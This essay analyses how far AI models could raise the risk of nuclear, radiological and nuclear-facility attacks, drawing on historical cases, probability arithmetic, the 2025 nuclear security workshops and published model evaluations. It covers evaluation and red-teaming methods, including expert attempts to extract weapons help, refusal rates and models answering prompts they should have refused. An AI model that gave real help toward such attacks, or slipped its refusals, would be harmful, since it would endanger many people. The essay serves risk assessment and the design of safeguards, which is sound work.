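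I expect that an AI model that learned mostly from text can still give some help with tacit knowledge, because tasks that once depended on such knowledge can stop depending on it. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, and now laboratories buy a machine. A model could also help people diagnose their own mistakes, which is part of what a good teacher does. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that the models of mid-2025 were still weak teachers of practical skills, though later models may be better.

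### Aum Shinrikyo and the Khan network

Aum Shinrikyo is probably the best-known case of a terrorist group that seriously wanted a nuclear weapon. This Japanese religious movement, which released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had a lot of money, trained scientists and thousands of followers in Russia, where it looked for weapons and expertise. It also bought a remote sheep station in Western Australia, partly because it was interested in uranium. It never obtained fissile material, and its chemical and biological work went much further than its nuclear work.

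Aum's failure supports the view that material is the main barrier. It doesn't show how hard building a weapon is, because the group never reached that stage. It also shows that groups switch between weapons, which makes uplift harder to estimate. A model that made nuclear weapons look more achievable could draw a group away from a chemical weapon it was capable of making.

States can buy help, as the network around the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan shows. Khan brought enrichment knowledge home from his work at Urenco, a European company, and later sold enrichment technology to other countries. Dennis writes, relying on news reports, that in 1982 China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. The gift seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's own bomb, because Pakistani engineers still had to learn how to build one.

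Khan also apparently promised Libya a complete, ready-to-run system. When Libya gave up its programme in 2003, it had a lot of equipment and weapon design documents, but no enrichment plant that could produce a useful quantity of material. Iran also began with technology from Khan's network, but by May 2025, after nearly four decades of work, it had accumulated 408.6 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, according to the IAEA figures in Kristensen and Korda. The two countries differed less in what they bought than in whether they had enough engineers to make it work. If that is right, an AI model that could partly substitute for those engineers would matter most to a country like Libya.

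### How much could perfect help with building add?

A calculation with invented chances shows why the dispute over building matters so much. Suppose a group has a 0.001 chance of obtaining material, a 0.8 chance of building a working device once it has the material, and a 0.5 chance of delivering the finished device. Each number includes the chance of avoiding detection during that stage. The overall chance is

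$$0.001 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.0004$$

If an AI model helped so much that building always succeeded, the overall chance would rise to 0.0005, only 1.25 times what it was before.

If the chance of building is 0.1 instead, the overall chance without AI is 0.00005. The same perfect help raises it to 0.0005, which is now a tenfold increase. In general, if $p_b$ is the chance of building without AI, help with building can multiply the overall chance by at most $1/p_b$, because the chances of obtaining material and delivering the device cancel out of the ratio.

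So a material bottleneck limits the relative uplift from AI help with building only if building is already likely to succeed. Getting material is by far the step least likely to succeed in both versions of the example, yet the possible relative uplift differs by a factor of eight. The bottleneck does always cap the absolute risk, because no amount of help with building can raise this group's chance of success above 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. A developer whose policy refers to a "significant" or "substantial" increase should therefore decide whether it means a relative or an absolute one.

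Sceptics who stress how hard it is to build a weapon see less danger today than people who think it is fairly easy. But the sceptics should worry more about a model that makes building easier, because AI has little room to help if building is already fairly easy.

AI help with one stage would probably affect the others too, which the example doesn't account for. A group that thinks it can build a device has more reason to try for material. If perfect help with building also led the group in the first version to try harder, and so doubled its chance of obtaining material to 0.002, the overall chance would be 0.001, which is 2.5 times the starting figure instead of 1.25. Even a confident but wrong answer from the model could encourage an attempted theft, which is a serious danger even if the device would never have worked.

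Another dependence has the opposite effect. A group able to get material out of a guarded site is likely to be more capable than most, so the relevant $p_b$ is that group's chance of building a device, which is higher than an average group's. This reduces the possible uplift from help with building. Because a single estimate for "terrorists" hides both effects, developers should ask experts for the chance that a group which had managed to get the material would go on to build a device, and ask separately how a belief in success would change the group's behaviour.

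### Recent research on AI and non-state groups

The main open research from 2025 and 2026 emphasizes material. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that the main bottleneck is access to high-quality nuclear material, not hazardous knowledge. It argues that physical barriers and mature security substantially reduce the AI risk to nuclear materials and facilities, more than in biology or cybersecurity. It expects AI to accelerate existing threats more than create new ones, and suggests that testing and strengthening security at nuclear sites may be a better focus than the capabilities of AI models.

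Case Lackner and Kara agree that material is the main bottleneck, and say that a non-state group might be able to build a crude device using public information. If public information is enough, $p_b$ is already fairly high for a capable group and a chatbot adds little to it. The nuclear result from Gupta and colleagues also suggests low uplift, though for only one model.

There are three reasons not to rely too heavily on this research. First, the two reports are less independent than they look, because both came from the same 2025 workshops, which the AI industry's own Forum funded. Second, the workshops produced expert judgement rather than measurements, and the Forum calls its findings preliminary. Third, the workshops covered only the security of materials and facilities, so nobody there tried to test whether AI helps people build a weapon.

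The research also gives reason for more concern. Protecting nuclear material depends partly on keeping information about it out of the wrong hands, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, and the experts thought AI might weaken this protection by helping people gather and combine scattered facts about a site (theft and sabotage need their own threat model). If AI does weaken it, the 0.001 chance of obtaining material in the worked example could rise. Doubling it to 0.002 while leaving building at 0.8 doubles the overall chance to 0.0008, a much larger effect than perfect help with building had. Some of the experts doubted that the newest models add much here, since software could already sift large amounts of data. But given this arithmetic, even modest help with obtaining material would deserve more attention than excellent help with a step that is already likely to succeed.

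### State programmes

To obtain fissile material, a government mostly needs engineering, money, time and political will. Every state with a civil nuclear industry has some ability to make fissile material that it could use in weapons, according to the appendix in Kristensen and Korda. AI help with ordinary engineering, procurement or concealment could matter more to a state than to a terrorist group, because a state can act on it. Anthropic's safety policy used to include a threshold for models that could substantially help state programmes.

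Time is a better measure of this kind of uplift than the chance of eventual success, since a determined state with enough resources may well succeed anyway. Dennis argues that the months or years a programme loses to trial and error give other governments a chance to think and act. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that foreign intelligence has a 10% chance of discovering a secret programme in any given year. A ten-year programme would stay hidden with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. If AI shortened it to seven years just by helping engineers work faster, without providing any secrets, that probability would rise to $0.9^{7}$, or about 48%.

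Nuclear programmes are hard to hide today. Even South Africa's relatively small covert programme was well known to US intelligence, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi. But inspections work only while inspectors have access. After Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA pressed Iran to let inspections restart and asked for a special report on its enriched uranium (IAEA, 2026). By March 2026 that uranium was no longer under inspection, and outsiders could not say whether production continued. A state in this position has less need to hide its work from inspectors, so faster engineering would help it more.

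There are good arguments that AI will add little for states. A government can train specialists, hire foreigners, buy equipment and run AI models on its own computers, beyond the reach of any developer's filters, so it could get much of the same help without any particular developer's model. A programme also needs more than information. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) treats a nuclear weapons complex as a large system of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings. An AI model supplies at most some of the skills. Iraq was among the most successful buyers of equipment before 1991, but by the end of the Gulf War it had still not solved all its problems with producing material or designing a weapon.

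The Iraqi case can also be read the other way. Iraq had money and equipment but lacked the skill to use them well, and a strong engineering assistant might narrow that kind of gap. The effect would probably be largest for states with some industry but too few experienced engineers, because rich nuclear powers already have the engineers and the poorest states have no plants for an assistant to help with. How much a model could contribute depends on how far it can replace judgement that people gain from practice. The weapons designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that their computer codes had not removed the need for such judgement, but those codes were simulation programs of the 1990s, which are very different from present-day AI models.

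Published research on AI and state programmes is hard to find. Case Lackner and Kara and the Frontier Model Forum both focus on theft and sabotage at civilian facilities, and their reassuring point about guarded material doesn't apply to a government that makes its own. A developer that finds low uplift for terrorist groups can't assume the same for states. The developer needs a separate threat model for states, with years saved and the chance of discovery as the main quantities, and will need help from governments to estimate them.

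## Assess radiological devices and nuclear facilities separately

The fissile material barrier doesn't apply to a radiological device, which uses a radioactive source of the kind found in hospitals, factories and laboratories in nearly every country. Nuclear facilities need their own threat model because an attacker could sabotage one to release radiation or steal fissile material from it.

| Threat | Main barrier today | What is secret | Main harm |
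|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear device | Getting fissile material | Weapon design and much about producing the material | Mass death from blast, heat and radiation |
| Radiological device | Controls on radioactive sources, and police work | Little of the science, but some details of site security | Contamination, cost and fear |
| Theft or sabotage at a nuclear facility | Guards, physical barriers and limited knowledge of the site | Much of the site's security | Fissile material in criminal hands, or a large release of radiation |

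### How governments control radioactive sources

Hospitals use radioactive sources to treat cancer, and companies use them to sterilise medical equipment and inspect structures. The IAEA sorts sources into five categories, mainly by how badly they could injure someone who came into contact with them. National regulators, including the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), use these categories to decide how strictly licence holders must protect a source.

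According to the National Academies' *Radioactive Sources* (2021), a study by scientific advisers to the US government, the number of US sources in the two most hazardous categories had grown by about 30% in 12 years. The advisers thought the system for ranking sources by hazard left out much of the harm. Computer models and past accidents suggested that even a release too small to make anyone ill immediately could do serious, lasting social and economic damage. The advisers recommended that the IAEA and the NRC also consider later cancers and economic and social effects when ranking sources, and revise their security rules to match.

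US agencies still disagree about this. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has criticised the NRC for leaving socioeconomic consequences out of its rules. It found that the NRC had not acted on 11 of its 18 recommendations from 2012 to 2024, while NNSA and the customs service had carried out almost all of theirs. The NRC has pointed to a government task force that in 2018 found no significant gaps that agencies weren't already addressing. A bill introduced in February 2025 would make the NRC weigh these consequences, but a year later GAO reported no progress on it. By June 2026 the NRC had implemented none of the nine recommendations that GAO had marked as priorities a year earlier, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). That report lists the security of radioactive sources among the urgent areas.

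Radioactive sources go missing fairly often, but seldom because someone wants to do harm. In the IAEA's incident database, which Physics Today summarises, 60% of the cases since 1993 involved radioactive material other than nuclear material. The agency saw no likely link to trafficking or malicious use in 68% of all cases, many of which involved improper disposal or a forgotten source that turned up in scrap metal. It couldn't determine the intent in another 24%. Reports about non-nuclear material have risen over the long term, which the agency links partly to better detection and reporting. Only 34 of the 145 participating states reported incidents in 2025, according to Nuclear News, and it's unclear from the total how many of the others had nothing to report.

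### The Goiânia accident

The best-known case of a lost source happened in Goiânia, in central Brazil. Around the end of 1985 a private clinic moved out and left a cancer-treatment machine behind without telling the licensing authority. According to the IAEA's 1988 article *Radiation sources*, two people took the part containing the source in September 1987, hoping it had scrap value. They broke it open at home and sold the remains to a junkyard. The junkyard's owner noticed that the material glowed blue in the dark, and over several days friends and relatives came to look at it and took fragments home. About two weeks passed before a doctor recognised the symptoms of radiation exposure.

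Four people died and 20 needed hospital treatment. The authorities monitored about 112,000 people and found 249 of them contaminated. *The radiological accident in Goiania* (1988), the IAEA's full account, reports that 28 people had radiation burns. Officials evacuated 200 people from 41 houses and demolished seven houses. The clean-up lasted until March 1988 and produced 3,500 cubic metres of radioactive waste, more than 275 lorry loads.

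The IAEA attributes the volume of that waste to the very strict clean-up limits that officials chose after the accident under political and public pressure, and adds that the benefits of such limits do not always outweigh the economic and social harm. Even with measurements, residents' fear was hard to dispel. Brazil's nuclear energy commission found that residents judged whether their homes were clean by whether the commission's workers would accept a glass of water or a cup of coffee.

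Goiânia is only a rough guide to a deliberate attack. Nobody there meant any harm, but some people received high doses because they handled the material for days without knowing what it was. An attack could therefore kill more people or fewer. Still, the pattern of few deaths and great disruption matches what a National Academies committee told Congress in its 2024 report, *Nuclear Terrorism*. The committee thought terrorists were more likely to use a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material, than a nuclear weapon, because the materials are easier to obtain. It considered a dirty bomb's risk to lives "dramatically lower" but expected significant economic damage and public fear. The committee had access to classified information, so its judgement deserves more weight than most public assessments.

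### What AI could add when knowledge is not the main barrier

If people who had a radioactive source could usually manage the remaining steps without AI, AI help with those steps could add little, for the same reason as with building a nuclear device. A developer might therefore expect less uplift for radiological devices than for nuclear ones.

Gupta and colleagues found the opposite. In their study, AI materially improved novices' radiological plans but not their nuclear ones. This may be partly because public information takes effort to find, check and organise, so a chatbot can help a novice without revealing secrets. The nuclear plans also covered only acquiring and moving material, where physical barriers are strongest, so the model may have had little to improve.

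A large improvement in plan quality could still mean only a small increase in risk if controls on radioactive sources would stop most of these people. The finding justifies testing radiological uplift carefully, but converting it into a probability requires an estimate of how often people get past those controls.

Motive probably matters more for radiological devices than for nuclear ones. If sources are fairly accessible and the science is open, lack of interest and fear of arrest must explain much of why radiological attacks are so rare. AI might strengthen or weaken motive, and tests of weapons knowledge can't measure either effect. The 2024 committee worried that technical information online could encourage groups to seek nuclear material, and an encouraging chatbot could have a similar effect. An accurate answer about the likely number of deaths might instead discourage someone who wants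 to kill many people, or lead them to consider another weapon.

AI could also increase the harm from an attack without helping anyone carry it out. People can spread false rumours without knowing anything about radiation, and *Nuclear Terrorism* warned that misinformation could interfere with the emergency response. This matters especially for radiological devices because fear causes so much of the damage. For the same reason, developers should be careful about making a model refuse questions about radiation. Brazil's commission concluded after Goiânia that good public information is essential to prevent panic, and a chatbot that wouldn't explain contamination to a frightened resident could add to the panic.

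### Whether a radiological attack would meet a mass-casualty threshold

A developer's policy might require stronger protections once a model substantially helps someone cause 1,000 deaths. An event on the scale of Goiânia, where four people died, would fall far below that threshold. But according to the NRC's summary of a 2019 audit, GAO assumed that a large dirty bomb could lead to about 1,500 deaths from the evacuation and up to $30 billion in damage and clean-up costs. That scenario would meet the threshold if the policy counts deaths from an evacuation, but probably not if it counts only deaths from radiation.

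If a policy had a separate limit for economic damage, for example $10 billion, GAO's scenario would qualify even if nobody died. GAO and the NRC similarly disagree about whether the harm that matters is the injury from radiation or everything that follows from the attack. The $30 billion figure is an assumption about a large device, not a forecast, so a developer should ask experts for a range that includes the many attempts that would do little damage.

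A threshold based only on direct deaths can hide uplift. If a model tripled the chance of a radiological attack, its developer could still truthfully report that the model had not crossed the threshold, and readers might conclude that it provided no help. Developers can avoid this confusion by estimating uplift and severity separately.

Sabotage of a nuclear power plant is more likely to reach a mass-casualty threshold than a radiological device. Case Lackner and Kara cite the 1986 Chernobyl accident, whose radiation effects are still significant nearly 40 years later, as an example of what sabotage could cause. A developer could therefore reasonably place radiological devices below its threshold and facility sabotage above it, which it can't do with a single combined category.

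### The 2025 workshops on nuclear facilities

The main open work on AI and nuclear facilities comes from a series of meetings in 2025. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a non-governmental research organisation, ran them with the Frontier Model Forum. AI developers and international nuclear security experts met online in July and October, and the organisers consulted other experts individually and in groups. A half-day meeting and a panel discussion followed in December, with speakers from the IAEA and Interpol.

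The nuclear security experts consistently named two outcomes as the worst, according to the Frontier Model Forum. One is the theft of nuclear material in a form and quantity that someone could use in a nuclear device. The other is sabotage of a nuclear facility that severely harms people and the environment. Each country sets its own threshold for unacceptable radiological consequences, though Case Lackner and Kara note that the term generally means harm to people outside the site.

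Case Lackner and Kara divide an attack into three phases: choosing a target, planning and acquiring the necessary skills, and carrying it out. The participants generally agreed that AI would help mainly with the first two, because those depend most on gathering and processing information. At the highest-risk facilities, an attacker would probably still need physical access, which a chatbot can't provide.

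Planning matters because nuclear sites have several layers of protection, an approach called defence in depth. Suppose a site has three layers and an attacker has a 10% chance of passing each one. The chance of passing all three is $0.1^3$, or 1 in 1,000. If better information raised each chance to 15%, the overall chance would be $0.15^3$, or about 3.4 in 1,000. The attacker would be more than three times as likely to succeed, even though no single layer would look much weaker.

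If AI helped with only one layer, the overall chance would rise to 1.5 in 1,000. The risk therefore depends on how many layers rely on the attacker not knowing something. Armed guards and thick walls still work against someone who knows about them. That is a good reason to expect AI to matter less here than in fields where an attacker mostly needs information.

Small gains from successive models can accumulate, though the experts who doubted that the newest models add anything new may be right that each adds little to the one before. If eight successive models each raised an attacker's chances by 10%, those chances would more than double overall ($1.1^8 \approx 2.1$), although no single release would look important. A developer should therefore compare its model both with the tools people already have and with a fixed baseline from before such models existed.

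The Frontier Model Forum paid for the Vienna report's workshops, and Zaheed Kara, who wrote the report with Sarah Case Lackner, appeared on the December panel as an AI safety manager at the Forum. Case Lackner used to work on nuclear security at the IAEA. She and Kara describe the report as independent research, but its conclusions would be more credible if nuclear experts with no industry funding also reached them.

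### Does studying facilities avoid the secrecy problem?

Experts at the workshops said that AI risk in this field is hard to assess without access to highly classified information. The Frontier Model Forum says this problem "can be effectively avoided" by studying the security of nuclear materials and facilities instead of weapons. But it also says that much of the critical information about security procedures, weaknesses and threat scenarios is itself sensitive or classified, depending on the country and facility.

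These statements are hard to reconcile if "avoided" means that the secrecy is gone, but the change of subject does make secrecy easier to work with. Most information about how a civilian plant is protected is not Restricted Data, so it is not automatically secret. General security principles are public, and the Forum believes that nuclear security experts can describe credible threats without revealing sensitive details. The people who run a plant know whether a model's claim about it is correct. They can't tell the public, but a developer might be able to arrange a confidential check with a willing operator and its regulator.

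Another advantage is that if a model found a real weakness in a plant's security during a test, the operator could fix it, which would make the model's answer useless. Nobody can do the same for a weapon design, because the physics it relies on can't be changed.

But a developer still can't write an open test about real sites, because questions about the weaknesses of actual plants, with correct answers attached, would be a guide for attackers. A test about an imaginary plant would be safer, with experts supplying both the plant's documents and the answer key. It would show how well a model reasons about an invented plant, which may differ from how well it handles the large and messy public record of a real one. The Forum lists developing tests that need no sensitive information as future work.

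Besides state programmes and the building of a device, the changed question leaves out radioactive sources and military stocks, which contain most of the world's highly enriched uranium. Case Lackner and Kara say in a footnote that their reasoning also applies to places that hold highly radioactive material, but they exclude these places to keep the project manageable.

The most surprising omission is radioactive sources. The Frontier Model Forum says its AI-Nuclear workstream covers both nuclear and radiological threats, and the National Academies committee considers a dirty bomb more likely than a nuclear weapon. It is reasonable for a first project to start with the most destructive outcomes, but a developer can't cite the workshops as evidence that radiological risk is low, because the participants didn't study it.

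The Frontier Model Forum also says that little of the knowledge useful for attacking a nuclear site is specifically nuclear, and that much of it would apply to other critical infrastructure. An AI company's nuclear team may therefore test only knowledge of weapons while its cybersecurity team tests only hacking, so nobody tests whether a model can help plan a physical attack on a guarded site. The company should assign that testing to a particular team.

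### Who has to act

Case Lackner and Kara conclude that AI developers and the nuclear sector share the responsibility, but that it falls disproportionately on the nuclear sector. Facilities differ greatly and keep many details secret, so developers can't design filters against every possible misuse. Anyone can also disable the protections on a model whose weights are public, and some developers may not add any.

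This conclusion is probably right, even though it suits the industry that funded the workshops. Only operators can change how they guard a site, and better security works against attackers whichever AI model they use, if any. But the nuclear sector should not necessarily bear all the cost. AI developers are changing the threat that operators have to plan for, so there is a fair case that they should help pay for the response, or at least provide staff and early access to models.

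Only developers can do some tasks. Case Lackner and Kara want developers to stop their models from reconstructing non-public information about sensitive parts of a facility. They also want developers to tell nuclear security experts what current models can do, since operators may otherwise plan for the models of two years ago. They recommend regular informal meetings where neither side attributes remarks to anyone, so that people can discuss sensitive matters.

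Plant operators need to consider safety, physical security and cybersecurity together. An analysis that treats them separately may miss a problem that affects all three, and AI might help an attacker find it. Regulators have to set the requirements and decide how much information about plants to publish. Many countries release detailed documents so that residents and experts can challenge a project. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this openness may have been less risky when people had to request papers and read them one by one. Withholding more would make an attacker's work harder but would also weaken public oversight, and it can't recall what people have already copied. (Developers could filter some of it out of training data, though a model with internet access might still find it.)

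Responsibility for a radioactive source starts with the licence holder. After Goiânia, the IAEA concluded that nothing can reduce the duty of the person responsible for a source to keep it secure, and that regulation can't replace it. Regulators decide which sources need the strictest protection and whether to count economic harm. AI developers can do less here than in the other two cases, because much of the relevant information is already public and has ordinary medical and industrial uses.

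Governments can also help to remove radioactive sources. NNSA has helped US hospitals and laboratories replace some of them with X-ray machines, which contain no radioactive material to steal. The National Academies found that X-ray machines work as well as radioactive sources for treating donated blood, but that some industrial uses have no good substitute yet. Disposing of old sources is expensive. In some poorer countries, switching to other cancer treatments harmed patients because hospitals lacked trained staff and suitable infrastructure. In such places, the advisers recommend protecting existing sources better while building up the staff and infrastructure needed to replace them.

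## Test a model with unclassified information

The closest precedent for a nuclear uplift study is the Nth Country Experiment. In spring 1964, the US weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two young physicists to design a nuclear weapon using only published information. American analysts were worried at the time about which countries would get the bomb next.

### The Nth Country Experiment

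David Dobson and David Pipkorn had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The team had to produce a "credible" design with a "militarily significant" yield, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a non-governmental group that publishes declassified records. The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took three.

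The physicists could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers, but they had to avoid all classified information. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, because someone who knew the answer might have revealed with a raised eyebrow that they were on the right track. They also received Q clearances, which allow access to Restricted Data, because their own design would count as Restricted Data.

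Dobson and Selden's finished design went through a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. They learned the result only after their final briefing at Livermore. Dobson recalled that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, told them the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. The experiment's conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon.

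Frank told officials that only two facts about the experiment were unclassified: the physicists had used only unclassified sources, and they had succeeded. According to the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003), the Department of Energy partly declassified the report in 1995 but removed the list of publications that the physicists had read. The major conclusions and most of the technical content are also still secret. Although the listed publications were public, knowing which ones were sufficient for designing a weapon would be very useful to the next person who tried.

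Outsiders therefore can't check how well the design would have worked. The Nuclear Museum notes that some experts doubted the physicists' confidence. Two of these experts wrote a critique included in the original report, but the public version is so heavily redacted that their objections are unclear.

The experiment needed graders with access to classified information. Nobody was going to build and explode the device, so graders could judge the design only by comparing it with what weapons designers already knew, which was secret. The three physicists could design the device from library materials, but they could not use those materials to check that they had got it right.

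As an uplift study, the experiment has obvious gaps. It had one team and no comparison group. The team was also unusually able. Frank put the three in the top quartile of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. Most importantly, the experiment tested only design. The team assumed that their imaginary country had laboratories and factories, and one appendix lists plutonium production as the major expense. Nobody had to obtain fissile material or build anything, so the experiment did not test the barrier that most specialists consider the highest.

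The experiment provides a rough baseline for AI. If three good physicists could produce a credible design from the open literature of the 1960s in about three person-years, a model that helped similar people produce the same design would add little to what they could eventually do. It could still add a lot by cutting the time to a few months, or by making the work possible for people with much less training. Tests that measure only a model's factual recall would miss both effects.

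A developer should not repeat the experiment with a chatbot. It could easily have the model attempt a weapon design, but it has no lawful way to grade the result, and a tester who sees such an attempt should stop and call counsel.

### What a developer can test instead

Four kinds of test are possible with open information, and the examples below are all lawful and harmless.

| Kind of test | Example | What it measures | What it can't show |
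|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Textbook questions on radioactive decay or how a power reactor works | Whether the model has absorbed the open literature | Whether it can put the facts to use, or has worked out anything secret |
| Troubleshooting | A radiation detector gives false readings, and the model has to find the fault | Practical reasoning about nuclear equipment | How much of the skill carries over to weapons work |
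| Refusal tests | Requests for harmful help, mixed with similar requests from students and patients | How often the model agrees to answer | Whether its answers would be correct or useful |
| Planning | Scheduling a difficult engineering project in another industry | Skills that a weapons programme shares with lawful projects | Whether physical barriers would stop the plan anyway |

Knowledge questions are the easiest to run, but troubleshooting questions may reveal more about a new model. For example, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) compared that model with its predecessor on two kinds of biology question. Nova Premier scored 84% on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, two points higher than its predecessor. On ProtocolQA, which asks the model to correct a deliberate error in each of 108 laboratory procedures,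 it scored 48%, compared with its predecessor's 34%. A developer that used only the knowledge questions would have missed most of the improvement.

A nuclear version of ProtocolQA could use mistakes in hospital shielding calculations or in the maintenance of radiation monitors. Question writers should avoid enrichment and reprocessing, and should check the export rules before writing detailed questions about reactors.

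Troubleshooting and planning tests also let a developer give the same tasks to people with and without the model. For example, the developer could ask 100 engineering students to plan the construction of an ordinary chemical plant and measure how much time AI saves them. This measures actual uplift, though in a different activity. The result is most relevant to state programmes. For a terrorist group without fissile material, it's relevant mainly as a sign of how quickly general skills are improving.

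Refusal tests carry a small risk that the model will comply and produce information that nobody on the team should read. The tester can reduce this risk by capping replies at a sentence or two, which is usually enough to see whether the model has refused.

### Knowledge and willingness to answer

AI companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a low score can mean that the model didn't know the answer or that it declined to give it. If a model answers a share $w$ of the questions and gets a share $k$ of those right, its score is

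$$\text{score} = w \times k$$

A score of 20% could come from a model that answers every question and is usually wrong ($w = 1$, $k = 0.2$), or from one that refuses three-quarters of the questions and gets most of the rest right ($w = 0.25$, $k = 0.8$). The second model is much more worrying, because someone may find a way around its refusals.

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* gives an example from biology. A version of GPT-4.5 without refusal training, which OpenAI calls "pre-mitigation", scored 59% on questions about one stage of making a biological weapon and between 0% and 28% on the other four stages. The version with refusal training scored 0% on all five. The 0% scores are evidence that the refusals work, but they don't measure what the model knows.

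A model can also answer questions it should refuse. Krishna and colleagues report that when experts put 120 biology prompts to Nova Premier, the model refused 17% outright and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that the experts had said it should definitely not answer. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy. Neither company's report has comparable results for nuclear questions.

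A developer should measure knowledge ($k$) on a version without refusal training and willingness ($w$) on the version it plans to release, and report the two separately. Knowledge matters most if someone could steal or download the model's weights, because they could then remove its refusals. For ordinary users of a hosted model, willingness matters most.

### OpenAI's tests of o1

In December 2024 OpenAI published results for its reasoning model o1 that were some of the most detailed open results on nuclear and radiological risk. They are now mainly of historical interest, but they show what a company can learn without security clearances.

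OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes three tests. In the first, nine specialists with industry and government experience had 42 conversations with a pre-mitigation version of o1 and tried to get help with weapons development. They rated each conversation on OpenAI's four-level risk scale. They initially rated four conversations High, but additional experts reviewed those and lowered all four. The final ratings were 32 Low and 10 Medium.

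Under that procedure, only conversations initially rated High or above went to further reviewers, so a second opinion could correct an overestimate but not an underestimate. A developer could fix this with little extra work by also sending reviewers a random sample of the conversations rated Low or Medium. There were also only 42 conversations. Even if they were a random sample of what attackers might try, finding no High ratings is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

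The other two tests were multiple-choice. One had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, chosen with nonproliferation in mind, and the released version of o1 beat GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, by 20%. The other had 87 harder questions that required expert or tacit knowledge, and o1 scored 70%. Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT, wrote both sets.

With 87 questions, the 70% score has a 95% interval of about 60% to 79%, if the questions are treated as a sample from a larger pool. The score also combines subjects that need separate threat models, including radiation exposure, theft of radioactive sources and sabotage of power plants. Only two of the listed topics concern making fissile material or a nuclear device. If the topics were equally large, a model could answer every question on those two wrong and still score 80%.

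OpenAI used no classified information, so it could not fully assess some steps. It noted that a comprehensive evaluation would need the Department of Energy's involvement. Some of its nine specialists may have held clearances, but the "no comment" rule would have prevented them from using classified knowledge to grade an answer.

OpenAI's "Low" rating of o1 for this risk depended partly on the model's willingness to answer. The pre-mitigation version received ten Medium ratings. The version with refusal training refused every Medium and High prompt, but scored about the same as the pre-mitigation version on the 87 multiple-choice questions. So it still had the knowledge, and the multiple-choice format didn't trigger refusals.

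In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the published data might not describe the model that OpenAI released. He also argued that o1 did so badly on many of the risk tests that OpenAI had probably failed to bring out its full ability. He was criticising the tests as a whole, but his criticism applies to the nuclear ones too.

### What companies have published since

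OpenAI used the two question sets again in early 2025, without the expert conversations. Deep research, a system that searches the web for long periods before it answers, scored highest, with 77% on the set of 222 questions and 74% on the set of 87. On the smaller set, it answered only three more questions correctly than o1.

Later scores on these sets are hard to find. In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risk to a list of subjects for further research. The capabilities assessment in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* card, from July 2026, has chapters on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, but none on nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". That is true, but it is a weaker reason to stop testing radiological devices, because much more of the science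 behind them is public.

The most recent detailed result comes from Amazon. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by the firm Nemesys Insights with nearly 800 participants. The study found that the model meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of radiological attack plans, and Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring. The nuclear result was below Amazon's threshold. The report gives no effect sizes, so readers can't tell how large the radiological improvement was or how close the nuclear result came to the threshold.

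This matches the pattern Gupta and colleagues found. But both reports come from Amazon and Nemesys Insights and may describe overlapping work, so they shouldn't count as two independent findings.

Krishna and colleagues also write that the low results for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons confirm that Amazon's existing safety systems are effective, but the results don't show this. Participants may have got little nuclear help because the model refused, because it knew too little, or because better advice does little for a plan whose main obstacle is getting guarded material. Only the first would mean the safety systems had worked. Repeating the study on a version of the model without refusals would help to tell these explanations apart.

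Other large developers have published less. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) says that the company does not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities, and that it judges the risk from its models to be generally low because of strong international controls on weapons. This is a reasonable argument about the absolute risk from nuclear devices, but it is weaker for radioactive sources and isn't evidence about the model itself.

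Google's Frontier Safety Framework treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as one domain (*Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, 2025). Readers can't tell from a single verdict on that domain how a model did on nuclear questions. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, Mowshowitz complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that the company had run the framework's tests but published only a quick summary.

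### Public benchmarks

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the best-known public test of dangerous knowledge, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, but no nuclear section. The 2025 report by Krishna and colleagues mentions some radiochemistry among its topics, but their 2026 report leaves this out of the description.

Secrecy is the most likely reason for the gap. The WMDP team filtered out sensitive information before releasing the benchmark, and a team without clearances couldn't do that reliably for nuclear weapons.

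The gap is easy to overlook because companies use WMDP in chapters about CBRN as a whole. The automated tests that Krishna and colleagues present under that heading cover only biology and chemistry. Readers who see a good "CBRN benchmark" result should check whether any questions were about radiological or nuclear weapons.

FORTRESS, a benchmark that Scale AI released in 2025, tests whether models are willing to answer adversarial prompts that experts wrote from unclassified information. One of its three domains covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Each prompt has a harmless counterpart, which is used to check whether a model refuses too much. The scores are useful for comparing safeguards, but a model that answers a nuclear prompt may not have answered it correctly.

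### How to read the scores

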